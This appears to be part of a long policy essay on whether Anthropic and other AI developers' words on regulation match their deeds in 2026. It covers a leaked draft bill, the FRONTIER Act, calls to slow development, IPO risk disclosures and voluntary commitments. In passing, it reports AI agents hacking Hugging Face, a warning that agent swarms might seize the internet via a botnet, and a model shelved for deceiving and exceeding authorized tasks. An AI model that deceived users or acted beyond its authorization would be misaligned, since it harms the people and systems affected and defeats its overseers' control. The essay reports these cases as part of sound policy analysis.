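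The dispute is much weaker evidence about regulation. Anthropic was refusing a government order, which a company hostile to all regulation might also have done. The episode suggests that Anthropic will keep its own restrictions when they become expensive, but not that it will accept restrictions written by others or let officials check its compliance.

A law imposing the same limits would be a better test of Anthropic's views on regulation, though still not a hard one. Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026) reports that Senator Adam Schiff was writing one in March. Such a law would have applied to Anthropic's competitors too, so the company would have had good reason to support it even if it didn't favor regulation generally.

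### The Advanced AI Framework

In June 2026 Anthropic published the Advanced AI Framework, its plan for federal regulation. The plan starts with transparency, adds independent evaluation of powerful models, and ends with government authority to block or deter dangerous deployments. This was a large change from the company's position in July 2024, when it wanted the state to wait until harm had occurred before acting.

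Reuters reported in the Miami Herald that Anthropic also asked Congress not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law addressing catastrophic risks. Anthropic could decide for itself what counted as rigorous, much as DuPont could decide what counted as "credible" research on CFCs.

The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* called the timing deliberate, because Congress was negotiating a deal to trade preemption of state AI laws for online safety legislation, and Anthropic wanted to influence the terms. Anthropic probably did want that, but it is a normal reason to publish a policy proposal. The framework was more informative than the company's earlier statements because readers could check the later bill against it. Someone who read it in June would have expected Anthropic to ask for strong independent evaluation,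 a usable power to block models, and preemption only in exchange for both.

### The leaked draft and the FRONTIER Act

On October 16, Politico reported that Anthropic representatives had quietly pitched a draft bill to lawmakers. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework" and called them sensible policies that Congress should act on, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

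Critics compared it with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had introduced with four colleagues in July (Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires a developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year to check that it complies. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, a tier that includes Anthropic, must also undergo a deeper assessment of whether its precautions are adequate.

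| Issue | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the harm | More than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured | The same |
| Sources of the harm | A biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's control | The same, plus chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and serious crimes by a model acting without human oversight |
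| Who can stop a model | A federal judge in Washington, D.C., if the Commerce Department asks | The Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency |
| Evaluators | Register with Commerce and certify themselves | Need a license, which Commerce can revoke |
| Changes to the rules | Only by Congress | Officials review the rules for safety frameworks every year |
| State laws | Overrides state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, and stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk | Overrides similar rules, but does not include the ban on suspensions |

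### The threshold for blocking a model

Under the draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale in the table. Critics complained that this threshold was too high. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the figures came directly from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that the old figures had always been a compromise with industry, and that incidents such as the July hack of Hugging Face had since shifted the balance of power.

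FRONTIER uses the same figures as the draft, so they are a poor reason to prefer it. It also reserves its emergency power for "imminent" catastrophic risks, which it defines as present or impending. A model that could do no more damage than the Hugging Face hack would fall below the threshold in both bills. The list of sources is a real but narrower difference. A model that helped someone make a chemical weapon would meet FRONTIER's definition but apparently not the draft's.

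### The role of the courts

The main disagreement concerns what happens once a model meets the threshold. PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act* summarizes that bill as giving the Commerce Secretary emergency authority to suspend or limit a model. Anthropic's draft would have worked like this:

1. An independent evaluator finds an imminent risk and reports it to Commerce within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.
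2. Commerce decides whether to act. It must build its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's.
3. Commerce petitions the federal district court in Washington.
4. The judge decides every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluator, and must consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public.

Nathan Calvin of Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that it required the judge to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it available. A judge would presumably consider the second harm anyway, since the case would be about a risk of mass death or enormous damage. But only the developer's lawyers, not Commerce's, could quote the statute to support their argument about harm.

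Cimino said that Anthropic wanted a court to act quickly in an emergency, as courts can with dangerous workplaces and chemicals. He called the power to halt a model substantial and said the law should guard against its abuse, but he accepted that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses it. Mowshowitz replied that workplace hazards are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo. He also noted that under workplace safety law a judge can issue a temporary order before hearing the other side. He wanted officials to be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards.

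They differ in how much they trust Commerce. Suppose that suspending a model for two weeks costs $1 billion in total, and that leaving a dangerous one available for those two weeks does $5 billion of damage on average. Suspending first is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds one in five. Someone who trusts Commerce to act only on good evidence will expect the chance to be well above that when it suspends a model, while someone who expects officials to use the power against companies they dislike will not. Mowshowitz's argument gets stronger as the estimated damage rises, and it is strongest for risks that can't be reversed.

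Amodei later defended court review by arguing that it can make regulation stricter. In his view, officials who can block any model without justifying it may in practice be lax, while officials who have to prove their case in court tend to apply stricter standards. The argument has some merit, because clear legal criteria make it harder for a company to talk officials out of acting. But a judge in this process can only refuse a block that Commerce has requested, not order one it never sought. Review could therefore make the system stricter only by changing how Commerce prepares its cases, and the draft gave the department no authority to set the standards that would help it do so.

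### The evaluators

Both bills rely on outside evaluators. Anthropic's draft would let a developer pay its own evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, objected that with no licenses or standards, evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The payment rule doesn't prevent this, because an evaluator that is paid after a harsh report may still lose next year's contract to a more lenient competitor.

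Under FRONTIER, evaluators need a license and can lose it. To get one, an applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its methods for approval. If a model it has verified turns out to fall short, Commerce must revoke the license unless the evaluator had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. The licensing body could still make mistakes or play favorites. An administration that wanted to punish a developer might license only evaluators who shared its opinion of the company. The draft responded to that danger by setting no standards for evaluators at all. That went further than necessary, because Congress could have written minimum qualifications into the law itself.

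The draft's rules on blocking make this weakness matter more. Mowshowitz observed that an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information inside the company. A lenient evaluator might never send the 72-hour report, and Commerce would then have little other evidence to show a judge.

Hashim's other complaint was that only Congress could update the draft's rules, although Anthropic itself expected AI to advance very fast. FRONTIER is more flexible, with a yearly review, but officials can only raise, not lower, the thresholds of computing power, revenue and spending that determine which developers it covers. If dangerous models became cheaper to build, Congress would still have to act to bring smaller developers under the law.

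### The preemption clause

Anthropic had said for two years that Congress should override state AI safety laws only if it set a very strong federal standard. Anthropic's leaked draft would have overridden the main provisions of the California, New York and Illinois laws. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft covered state rules on disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting but left child safety and civil rights laws alone. By that description, it would also have overridden the central provisions of the Massachusetts proposal, which Anthropic was publicly praising as the strongest in the country.

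FRONTIER's preemption is similar in most respects, as Hashim acknowledged, and it has critics too. Its sponsors developed the bill from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged that earlier text the best federal framework yet proposed but harmful on balance, because it overrode so many state laws. ARI, an advocacy group that favors AI safeguards, responded to the newer bill with *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). Anthropic was therefore not alone in offering Congress broad preemption, but its draft went further by also stopping state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model than under existing law.

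Cimino conceded the most on this point. He said that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it to make clear that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and ensuring that developers can shut their models down. He also argued that the draft already protected state liability and whistleblower laws, and that some members of Congress would not vote for any AI bill without preemption. That last point describes the politics fairly and explains why a bill would contain preemption, but it doesn't explain why this one offered so little in return. The promise to revise is weak evidence in either direction, because Anthropic made it no more than four days after Politico's report, and almost any company would have done the same once its allies were angry.

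### Fear of the executive branch

Hashim found some of the draft's provisions better than FRONTIER's, including those on developers' security, models that escape containment, and the automation of AI research. A company that wanted only the lightest possible rules would have had no reason to add these, so the draft is unlikely to have been simply an attempt to avoid regulation.

He attributed the rest to how the government had treated the company, writing that the bill was clearly the work of a company "targeted by a capricious executive branch". The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic in the winter, and a court had come to its aid. In June the administration imposed the export ban on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Simple News Channel's *White House’s Anthropic move jolts Congress back into the AI debate* (2026) reports that several lawmakers were shocked and that days later the administration had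 still not formally briefed them. A company with that history might sincerely want strict safety rules and still insist that a judge approve any order to halt a model.

Fear of the White House explains the court clause better than it explains the rest of the draft. It is no reason to stop California's courts from suspending a model, or to let evaluators certify themselves. It doesn't fully explain the court clause either. According to Politico's account, as relayed in Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the text barred every other federal department and official from suspending a model. But Cimino said the bill would leave export controls and other national security powers in place. If he was right, the administration could have repeated what it did in June under the bill.

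Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic was more afraid of a government that might enforce rules against Anthropic than worried about whether the government could enforce them against everyone. That seems about right as a description of the text. This priority doesn't require bad faith, because a company's lawyers will naturally think first about how a bill could hurt their client. Legislators who receive a draft from a company should expect it to protect that company in ways the company's own staff may barely notice.

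### The exchange between Bullock and Amodei

In early December Bullock wrote that Anthropic's leaders had always been good at saying sensible things about frontier safety legislation, but that the company now had to accept being judged by its actions. Amodei replied on December 7, in the post containing his history of SB 1047, that Anthropic's conduct had been highly consistent with its words.

Most of the post listed work that outsiders had not seen. Amodei wrote that after SB 53 became law, Anthropic had pushed for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and that he believed it had played a key part in passing the Illinois law. He said it had also paid for political opposition to Leading the Future, the super PAC that fights state AI rules. For each opinion piece he published, he wrote, many such efforts went on behind the scenes and took up as much of his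 time.

Anthropic's CEO said his team wrote the federal draft after some congressional offices asked what the Advanced AI Framework would look like as legislation. He said the result was not a complete bill, or even a first draft of one. He accepted responsibility for packaging the text to look like a finished bill and for making the preemption clause too broad. He also said he had never read the text, because it was not a serious attempt to pass a law. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) adds that, by his account, the team had gone beyond its task and the company's position was unchanged.

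The post drew hostile responses from people who wanted less regulation and from people who wanted more. Some asked why the head of a private company was designing American law. Others accused him of trying to suppress openly available models that threatened Anthropic's business. The draft is evidence against that accusation, because its high bar for blocking a model would protect open models as much as closed ones.

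Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, replied with a six-step description of regulatory capture. In his account, chief executives write the laws that govern them, they fund politicians, the politicians pass those laws, regulators receive broad discretion, the industry shapes how they use it, and consumers suffer. Massie thought AI was at about the third step. The first two steps recognizably describe what Amodei had just said he was doing. The fourth step, broad discretion, does not fit the draft, whose critics complained that it gave regulators too little discretion.

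### Whose position is a company's position?

If Amodei didn't read the draft, it is weaker evidence of what he wants. Suppose a company that will put its business first has a 60% chance of circulating a text like this one. If the chief executive has to approve every word, a company that sincerely wants strict rules might have a 10% chance of doing so, and the likelihood ratio is six to one in favor of the company putting its business first. If staff can send out such a text without him, a sincere company's chance might rise to 30%, because lawyers and lobbyists make compromises that he would have rejected. The ratio then falls to two to one. The draft is therefore still evidence against Anthropic, but the admission makes it weaker.

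That assumes the admission is true. It benefited Amodei by separating him from an unpopular document. But it was also embarrassing for the head of a company that describes federal law as essential to preventing catastrophe, and colleagues or emails could expose it if it were false. On balance it is probably true, though it is hard to square with what the company said in October. The spokesperson called the text a bill that represented the framework, not a rough exercise, and urged Congress to act on its policies. Cimino said that the draft left out things Anthropic wanted, but he also defended most of its provisions.

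ExxonMobil made a related argument when it said that its lobbyist Keith McCoy had played no part in setting its policy. But McCoy was speaking without Exxon's authorization to someone he thought was a recruiter, whereas Anthropic's federal affairs team was doing its job when it gave the draft to congressional offices. Those offices had good reason to treat it as the company's position, and if a legislator had copied it into a bill, the resulting law would have been the same whether or not Amodei had read the draft.

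Amodei's history also makes it harder to blame the draft on his staff. He said he wrote most of the 2024 letter on SB 1047, which proposed similar restraint. The version of that bill he later called probably worthwhile left it to an official to ask a court to halt dangerous conduct, much as the federal draft did. The draft he hadn't read may have been careless about evaluators and states, but its caution about government power before harm occurs reflected a view he already held.

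Who best represents a company's position depends on what an observer wants to predict. Someone who wants to know whether Anthropic would back a strict bill in a public fight should give Amodei's record the most weight, because he takes over when the company considers a bill important. The draft should count for more when negotiating a bill's details with Anthropic's staff. Most legislation is settled in such negotiations, and a clause on who certifies an evaluator may never reach a chief executive.

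*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that sources considered a bill by Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune the only one with a chance before 2027. Newsquawk (2026) relayed a Punchbowl report that the senators had been close to proposing it when disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold. A company might hold up a bill because it was too weak or too strict, so the delay alone isn't evidence for either. It does suggest that the private requests Anthropic's staff made that autumn affected the bill's progress, even if its chief executive was not reading the drafts.

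Amodei has made his next campaign easier to judge. He said he would lobby in person at the state and federal levels in the coming months. He also said that in a serious effort he would read every word of a bill twice, spend weeks in Washington talking to members of Congress and probably publish the text. If he does all this and the bill still lets evaluators certify themselves and still stops states from suspending a dangerous model, he won't be able to attribute those terms to his staff.

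## The 2026 call by AI leaders to slow development

Three months before promising to lobby in person, Dario Amodei asked every frontier developer, including his own company, to slow down. The leaders of three competing developers said they agreed. These companies had taken different sides on state bills, so an observer could learn something by comparing their positions. Since they all said they supported slowing down, an observer has to look at what each company did next.

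### The employees' letter and the September essay

Staff had raised the idea before their executives did. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to back international work on ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. They feared that companies were close to automating AI research, and that models might then improve faster than anyone could understand or control them. They wrote that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

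The letter asked for the means to slow down rather than a slowdown itself, and it committed no employer to anything, so it is better evidence about the people inside these companies than about the companies' positions. In Yandle's terms, the staff included many Baptists, some of them senior.

Amodei (2026) went further on September 12, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). He was also alarmed by the July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. He warned that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

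He proposed a plan with three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

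Amodei also wrote that he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones, so developers would have had no good use for the time. He argued that an extra year or two of research on alignment, which aims to make models do what their developers intend, could now greatly reduce the risk. This explanation is convenient for Anthropic, which spent those three years catching up with OpenAI. But it implies that a company that gains time will spend it on safety, and outsiders can look for evidence of that.

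Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, reported Altman's and Musk's support the same day. Demis Hassabis, who led Google DeepMind, also backed the call, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called it a rare moment of agreement among the major laboratories and noted that other forces were still pushing them to go faster. These men gave up nothing by agreeing with an essay, so their support is weak evidence of their intentions.

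### Why the agreement is hard to interpret

Frontier developers spend heavily on new models partly because their rivals do. If they all slow down, each can spend less without losing customers to the others, and customers get slower improvement for the same price. Companies might therefore want a shared slowdown even if they thought AI was safe.

On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors.

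Amodei acknowledged in his essay that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the idea in November, most who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

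American law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for a rule, even one that would reduce competition. The subscribers' case is therefore stronger if the companies agreed among themselves to slow development than if they only called for legislation. The waiver request is poor evidence of motive, because a waiver would help companies that wanted to discuss safety as well as companies that wanted a cartel, though a narrow waiver would be less useful to a cartel.

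Anthropic's market position also makes its call for a slowdown harder to interpret. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked everyone to slow down. It was also preparing to sell shares and was advertising a market worth $30 trillion. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but he objected to letting the industry police itself. Anthropic's lead matters because a slowdown that affected every company equally would preserve it. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had put Anthropic in front in June but warned that the lead could be fleeting.

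Anthropic's lead may already have been shrinking by September. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that the company had struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter. But a company that is losing its lead also has reason to want a slowdown. Self-interest would explain Amodei's essay whether Anthropic was pulling ahead or falling back, so the company's market position doesn't help an observer much to interpret it.

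Musk's support is a little harder to explain this way, because his company was behind and a slowdown that preserved the rankings would keep it there. His support would be better evidence if he had accepted a specific limit.

Anthropic's initial public offering could have made Amodei either less or more likely to call for a slowdown. The company filed for it confidentially on June 1, and its shares began trading on November 19, according to a photo caption in BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). A company about to sell shares would normally promise fast growth, so a call to slow down was a risk. But investors could also take a warning that AI might soon be able to seize the internet as a sign that the technology is extremely powerful.

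### The five proposals of November

Amodei published a sequel on November 30, eleven days after the shares began trading. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a federal law with five elements:

- risk assessments that developers must carry out
- testing and auditing
- evaluators embedded inside the companies
- a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement
- pacing of the frontier as a whole

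The speed limit would be a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a developer could use a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government would also gain the power to block risky training. Amodei still opposed a general pause, which he considered infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

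Axios reported that David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture a year earlier, also called the November plan regulatory capture. Amodei's second essay contains two answers to this charge, both of which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei wrote that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company seeking a comfortable arrangement with its regulator would usually want the law to override stricter state laws and shield it from lawsuits. But these are only statements, and a few weeks earlier Anthropic had asked for broad preemption in a draft bill that was leaked.

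Smaller developers' objection to the cost of audits in Illinois applies here too, since embedded evaluators could cost more than an annual audit. Whether the November plan would hurt small companies depends on which models Congress chose to cover. A waiting period only for frontier models would slow the leaders and give everyone behind them time to catch up, which is nearly the opposite of the entry controls that Stigler described. The charge of capture is more plausible if it means that a few large companies would like the government to enforce a truce between them. In September, Amodei partly conceded the appeal of a truce when he wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

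Other critics thought Amodei was asking for far too little. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the September plan to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometers an hour to 50 when he should stop. After the follow-up to that plan, Häggström (2026) changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

### What Anthropic told investors

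A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, Form S-1, describing its business, finances and risks. Anthropic's became public on October 26. Investors can sue if a registration statement misstates or omits something that would have mattered to a reasonable buyer, and they generally don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The legal protection that listed companies have for honest forecasts doesn't cover IPOs.

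This liability makes the facts in an S-1 fairly reliable, but it also leads lawyers to list every risk they can think of, because a company can lose a lawsuit over a danger it left out and faces almost no penalty for listing one that never occurs. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent about 94 of roughly 300 pages on risks. Mowshowitz considered most of any S-1 repetitive boilerplate. A risk's inclusion therefore shows that lawyers thought it worth mentioning, but executives may not have thought it likely.

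Some of the entries are too unusual to be boilerplate. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern. It also told investors that its models now write much of its code and do some of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work. It added that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Before the filing appeared, The State of AI, a site that covers the industry, had predicted that lawyers would describe such dangers as regulatory exposure, reputational harm and liability, which they did in part, though they also stated the danger directly.

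Not everyone found the disclosures frank. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and was trying to sound like a normal company. Chakravorti (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the company wrote at length about risks to shareholders and said little about risks to everyone else. Securities law requires that focus on shareholders, so the omission is weak evidence of Anthropic's priorities.

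Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that Anthropic told investors its stance on safety could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". It also warned that the Pentagon dispute might cause customers to delay or cancel purchases. In September a divided appeals court had upheld the company's designation as a security risk. The filing is good evidence that Anthropic knew its positions could cost it business, but it doesn't show how much business the company would be willing to lose.

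The description of the business is more revealing than the list of risks. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told investors that it would accept embedded evaluators unilaterally, but that the rest of the pacing plan had to apply across the industry. He also found that its business plan centered on recursive self-improvement, which the company called "closing the loop", and that it expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to achieve this. Six weeks earlier, Amodei had written that developers must pursue the same process "very carefully, if at all".

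The essay and the S-1 don't contradict each other, because a company can plan to do something and also want a law that limits how fast anyone may do it. The essay is better evidence of which law Anthropic would support, but the S-1 is more useful for predicting what the company will do if Congress passes nothing.

The filing also shows how expensive a long slowdown would be. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports from an amended version of the filing that Anthropic had committed $895.4 billion to computing power. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. The company can pay only if it keeps growing very quickly. It could use the computers to serve customers instead of training new models, but customers are likely to pay more for better models.

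This figure supports two opposite conclusions. A company with such large bills would lose a great deal from a slowdown, so its call for one looks more like a costly signal. But it also has a strong reason to abandon the call once the bills come due. In CSET's terms, the contracts tie Anthropic's hands, but they commit it to growth. The second conclusion seems stronger to me only if there is no law, because a binding rule would also apply to rivals with large bills of their own.

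Outside shareholders can't easily force Anthropic to race. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the seven founders a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board, and Delaware law requires the company to balance profit against its public mission. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay from July, had considered five things that might hold Anthropic to a pause and dismissed four as already used up or never effective. The fifth depended on the prospectus. The terms on the prospectus's cover allow Anthropic's leaders to slow down but don't require it. If the company keeps racing, its founders can more convincingly cite pressure from competitors than pressure from shareholders.

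### What the companies did next

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| September 12 | Amodei calls for a slowdown, and Altman and Musk agree |
| September 28 | News breaks that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
| October | Anthropic agrees to outside assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models |
| November 9 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 |
| By November 17 | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra |
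| November 30 | Anthropic announces a 14-day wait and a delay in training its next model |

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks that users had authorized. Giving up a finished model is expensive, and a company indifferent to safety would be less likely to do it. But businesses don't want to buy a model that deceives them, and OpenAI had strong reason to avoid another incident like the one at Hugging Face. The decision is moderate evidence that OpenAI enforces its own standards and weak evidence that it wants the whole field to slow down.

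Both companies then released stronger models in November. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave Fable 5.2 a record score of 174 on its capabilities index, 5 points above the previous best, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same. The record had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the 5-point jump equaled about four months of progress at that rate.

These releases don't break any promise, because Amodei had written that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. The companies had probably also done much of the work on them before September. Still, the call itself did not slow frontier development.

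Anthropic delayed its own work at the end of the month. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to January, and would wait longer if its safety work had not progressed enough. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. The company had used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026) adds that more than 100 employees moved to safety work. The September essay implied that a company should use extra time this way.

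Six weeks is a real sacrifice when a rival's model is about as good. The exact cost is uncertain because Anthropic had been buying expensive short-term computing and could use idle training chips to serve customers. Investors didn't seem alarmed, since the shares were up about 8% on the morning of the announcement, though the rise could have had other causes. The announcement came too late to lower Anthropic's IPO price.

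The 14-day wait is a smaller step. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. The company calls this an experiment and says it may lengthen the period. The wait Amodei proposed for a law was four to six times as long.

If every model has to help build the next one, a 14-day wait limits development to roughly 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait limits it to about four. The time lost is shorter than the wait, because researchers can keep using the older model. If the new model makes research 25% faster, work that takes 14 days with the old model would take 11.2 days with the new one, so a 14-day wait delays research by about 3 days. If the new model makes research five times as fast, the same wait delays it by about 11 days.

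| Waiting period | Most generations in a year | Days lost per generation if research would be 25% faster | Days lost if it would be five times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 3 | 11 |
| 60 days | 6 | 12 | 48 |
| 90 days | 4 | 18 | 72 |

The wait delays little progress while models improve research modestly, and much more if self-improvement accelerates sharply. That is a sensible design for a speed limit, but it means Anthropic is giving up very little at present, so the experiment is weak evidence of its intentions.

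Häggström found the offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He assumed, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of rapid self-improvement from dangerous levels of capability. Over six generations, a 14-day wait would add at most 84 days. A wait of 60 to 90 days would add at most 12 to 18 months, which barely reaches the "extra year or two" that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the risk. Amodei answers that even a short wait stops a new model from starting immediately on its successor. That is true, but the added delay is too short by the standard of his first essay.

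### The collective-action defense

Anthropic can reply that it wants a long wait for every company and would gain nothing by waiting alone. If it waited 90 days and OpenAI did not, OpenAI would take the lead, the frontier would advance almost as fast, and the new leader might care less about safety. Economists call this a collective-action problem, in which each party does better by not cooperating even though all would prefer that everyone cooperate.

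The defense is logically sound. In the table below, higher numbers are better for the company. The two columns differ only in whether the company prefers a shared slowdown to a shared race.

| Outcome | Company that wants the rule | Company that only says it does |
|---|---|---|
| It races while its rival slows | 9 | 9 |
| Both slow | 8 | 5 |
| Both race | 5 | 7 |
| It slows while its rival races | 2 | 2 |

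Without a law, each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Seeing a company race therefore tells an observer nothing about which kind it is, and the likelihood ratio is one. The two companies' interests differ when a law might pass that makes both slow down, because the first would gain, getting 8 instead of 5, and the second would lose, getting 5 instead of 7.

The defense is narrower than it first appears, because a company can choose how long to wait. OpenAI unilaterally shelved a model in September and was level with the leader by mid-November, so a company can delay briefly without necessarily losing its place. Amodei's theory of how Anthropic does good, which he calls a "Race to the Top", also limits the defense. In this theory, rivals copy a responsible practice once recruits start citing it as their reason for choosing Anthropic. If this works as well as he says,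 some rivals should follow a company that is the first to wait longer. John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, who signed the letter, wanted laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

The best test would be a bill with a 60-to-90-day wait and a real chance of passing. A company that sincerely wanted the wait would support the bill, accept inspectors who could verify compliance, and not privately ask legislators to shorten the wait or add exceptions that suited its own models. A company using the defense as an excuse would praise the idea of a wait but object to each bill that proposed one.

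Before any bill gets that far, a company could publish a conditional promise, for example to wait 60 days as soon as OpenAI and Google DeepMind did the same. A sincere company would risk little, because the promise would take effect only once its rivals had matched it, while an insincere one would have to worry that its rivals might accept. The subscribers' lawsuit gives companies a legitimate reason to be careful about such offers, but they could ask antitrust regulators for guidance first. Without stated conditions, a company can always say that too few others have joined.

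The defense also can't excuse a company for failing to take measures that would hardly slow it down. Anthropic did well on this test when it gave METR access, and in November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. People who want stricter limits on the company can cite that finding. The White House has urged similar access across the industry, so observers can see which other supporters of the September call grant it.

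Anthropic's next decisions will also help show whether it meant what it said. If its rivals adopt waiting periods, or if Anthropic regains a clear lead, a longer wait will become less risky, and Anthropic should extend its own if it was sincere. If it still waits only 14 days, competition will no longer be a good explanation for the short wait.

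## Voluntary safety commitments and what companies did about them

Anthropic's 14-day wait is a promise about its own conduct, so outsiders may eventually learn whether the company kept it. AI companies have made many such voluntary commitments since 2023, some to governments and some in their own policies. ExxonMobil never had to pay the carbon tax it endorsed, but a company can keep or break a promise about its own conduct whatever legislators do. Of the positions companies state, these promises therefore come closest to being checkable.

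### The White House commitments

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies in four steps:

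1. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text.
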